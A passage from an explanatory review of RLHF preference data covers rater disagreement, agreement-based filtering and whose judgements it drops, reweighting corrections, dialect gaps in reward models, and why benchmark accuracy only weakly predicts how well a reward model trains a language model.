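The share of data removed can exaggerate how much people disagree. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of their samples because the criterion for comparing the answers was invalid, and 15% because the raters' preferences conflicted. If both percentages refer to the original samples, they removed 38% in total, less than half of it because of disagreement. They removed these samples from their benchmark, not their training data, so the filter affects what the accuracy figure means rather than what the model learned. The figure measures agreement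 with three doctoral students in computer science on pairs where their preferences didn't conflict.

### Why raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied why raters disagreed in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four raters each. Raters disagreed on 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs. The researchers sorted samples of these pairs by hand, and more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. Errors in the answers contributed to only 24% of the disagreements in the HelpSteer2 sample and 14% in the MultiPref sample. Most disagreements were therefore more like the one over the necklace question than the one over the faulty medical summary.

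They also trained reward models that predict both the average opinion and how much opinions vary. On MultiPref, one of these matched individual raters' choices 66.4% of the time, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model did so 66.3% of the time. A developer who compared only their accuracy would have missed that the new model was better at telling pairs raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Its AUC on this task was 0.62, while the ordinary model's was 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

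In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let people accept more than one answer. They showed 20 Malaysian participants three answers to each prompt and asked whether each was acceptable. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of the three people who judged them. The paper illustrates this with the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

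The 79% is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. People can also accept two answers while thinking one is better. The study shows that choosing a single winner discards answers that most raters would accept, but it doesn't show that those answers were equally good.

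A rater may not have a stable preference. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found 44 cases in a dataset called PRISM where someone had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The paper judged that in 25 of the cases the content gave people no basis for a stable preference. These were scores for single answers, not choices between two, and the 44 cases don't show how common the problem is because they were selected for being inconsistent. In a broader set of identical or nearly identical cases, about 20% of the repeated scores differed by at least 15 points.

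In PluriHarms, a second dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgement on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, on a 100-point scale. This may be partly because someone who rates nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering leads to better reward models.

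### Correcting for which pairs people labelled

Reweighting is a partial remedy. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) estimates how language models would rank if people had compared their answers on every prompt. It records the data as S × Y, where S is 1 if people labelled the pair, which is the same form as a lender's Z × Y*. It also counts ties as outcomes instead of discarding them.

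Their method combines predictions for all pairs with a correction based on human labels. The predictions can come from a language model acting as a judge. Suppose the judge predicts that model A wins on 700 of 1,000 prompts. People label a random 100 of them, including 70 where the judge predicted a win for A, and choose A in 60 of the 100. The judge's predictions overstate A's win rate by ten points, so the corrected estimate is 60%. If people had labelled some kinds of prompt more often than others, the correction would reweight the labels, as a lender can reweight data on funded loans.

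This method requires labels to be missing at random, with overlap. Those conditions are plausible if a developer chose which prompts to label from the prompts alone. They fail if the curator looked at the votes and dropped pairs on which people disagreed. The method ranks language models, so a developer would have to adapt it to measure a reward model's accuracy.

### Whose judgements get dropped

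A filter based on agreement can remove a minority's judgements much more often than the majority's. Suppose 20% of raters prefer an answer that everyone else rejects, and a curator keeps a pair only if three randomly chosen raters agree. A majority rater's vote is kept if the other two raters are also in the majority, which happens 64% of the time, while a minority rater's vote is kept only 4% of the time. The filter has no such effect if preferences don't differ between groups.

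There is some direct evidence about majority votes, which keep the item but discard the dissenting labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared models of how different demographic groups judge safety with a model trained on majority labels. Most groups consistently judged some content unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data annotation, argues that standard agreement measures encourage curators to remove dissenting raters or labels.

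Filters on text can also affect groups unequally. In interviews for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), one dataset curator described quality filters that removed African American and Hispanic American vernacular. This is one person's account and doesn't show how often such removal happens with preference data.

Reward models have lower measured accuracy on some dialects. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 comparisons in mainstream American English and on the same comparisons rewritten by a program in African American Language. Accuracy was lower on the rewritten comparisons for every model, by four points on average, and the difference was statistically significant for 12 models. The test assumes that the better answer remains better after the rewrite.

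The rewriting itself may account for part of the gap. In a separate test, all 17 models gave higher scores to mainstream English when a program had done the rewriting, but 11 of them gave higher average scores to the African American version when people had written both.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models' scores for possible answers to survey questions with the answers Americans had given. This comparison measures agreement with opinions, not accuracy. The models were closest to people from the South and people with less formal education, and rankings of demographic groups were fairly similar across models (an average correlation of 0.67).

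Neither study compared reward models trained with and without filtering, so the link between filtering and the gaps is an inference. The gaps could also come from the choice of raters or the text that the underlying language models learned from. There is also some evidence against this link, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits explained little or none of the inconsistency between raters. Removing inconsistent raters therefore might not remove one group more than another.

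The most useful experiment would count each group's judgements before and after filtering, then train a separate reward model on each version of the data. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) comes closer to this by varying the raters' demographics and how disagreement among them is handled. According to Chua and colleagues, it shows that these choices can change how a trained language model behaves.

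*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) proposes training reward models to match human preferences equally well across groups. But if developers measure this only on pairs that passed a filter, accuracy could be equal on those pairs and still differ between groups on the rest, as can happen with funded loans. Filtering for agreement can also preserve a bias that raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters working under the same stressful conditions may drift in the same direction and so still agree with one another. The paper proposes ways to test this but has no data on it yet.

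### From test accuracy to a better language model

Even a reward model that is accurate on every rated pair may be a poor guide for training, because the language model starts to write answers unlike the ones people rated as it trains. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks usually measure accuracy on other models' answers, whereas training applies the reward model only to answers from the model being trained.

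Suppose 90% of the rated pairs compare short answers and 10% compare long ones, and the reward model judges 90% of the short pairs and 60% of the long pairs correctly. Its test accuracy is 87%. If training leads the language model to write long answers 80% of the time, the reward model's accuracy on the new answers falls to 66%.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) corrects for this shift by weighting the rated pairs. Here, each long pair would get a weight of 80/10 = 8 and each short pair a weight of 20/90, or about 0.22. The developer retrains the reward model with these weights, then continues training the language model. In the paper's experiments, this gave better results than the standard method and required no new human labels. The correction can't help with a kind of answer that appears in none of the rated pairs. The paper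 also shows that without such a correction, training may never reach the best language model, even with unlimited data.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the language model trained with it. Language models trained with similarly accurate reward models could perform quite differently. One reason is that accuracy counts every mistake equally. Ranking two poor answers in the wrong order may do little harm if training makes both rarer, but ranking a poor answer above the best one could do a lot of harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adjusts accuracy for how much harm each mistake is likely to do in training. The adjusted measure usually predicted performance better, but the correlation could still be weak.

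The Skywork researchers tested four of their reward models by training two language models with each. The last two columns show the language models' average scores on four tests.

| Reward model | RewardBench (one benchmark) | Average of seven benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B after training | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, 8 billion parameters | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older, 27 billion | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
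| New, 4 billion | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New, 8 billion | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

RewardBench alone ranks the older 27-billion-parameter reward model above the new 4-billion-parameter one, but the new one produced better language models. The average of seven benchmarks ranks all four reward models in the same order as the quality of the language models they produced. Four reward models from one team can't establish a general rule, but the results suggest that a broader set of test pairs better predicts how well a reward model works in training, and that the new models' higher scores weren't due only to easy tests.

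Most of the final scores come from language models acting as judges, which adds another filter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that such a judge picked a winner in about 74% of the MultiPref pairs that divided people, and in 73% of the pairs on which people agreed. They also examined the 50 prompts most likely to divide people in WildBench, one of the four tests in the table. Twenty-one of these involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge always favoured the answer that complied.

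Asking people to judge the finished model avoids that bias but not all others. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers usually train a reward model because they don't know the true reward, so they can't check the reward model against it directly. Instead, they test the resulting language model, usually by human approval, which is also what the reward model learned from. If raters mistook confident errors for good answers in the training pairs, they will probably make the same mistake when judging the finished model.
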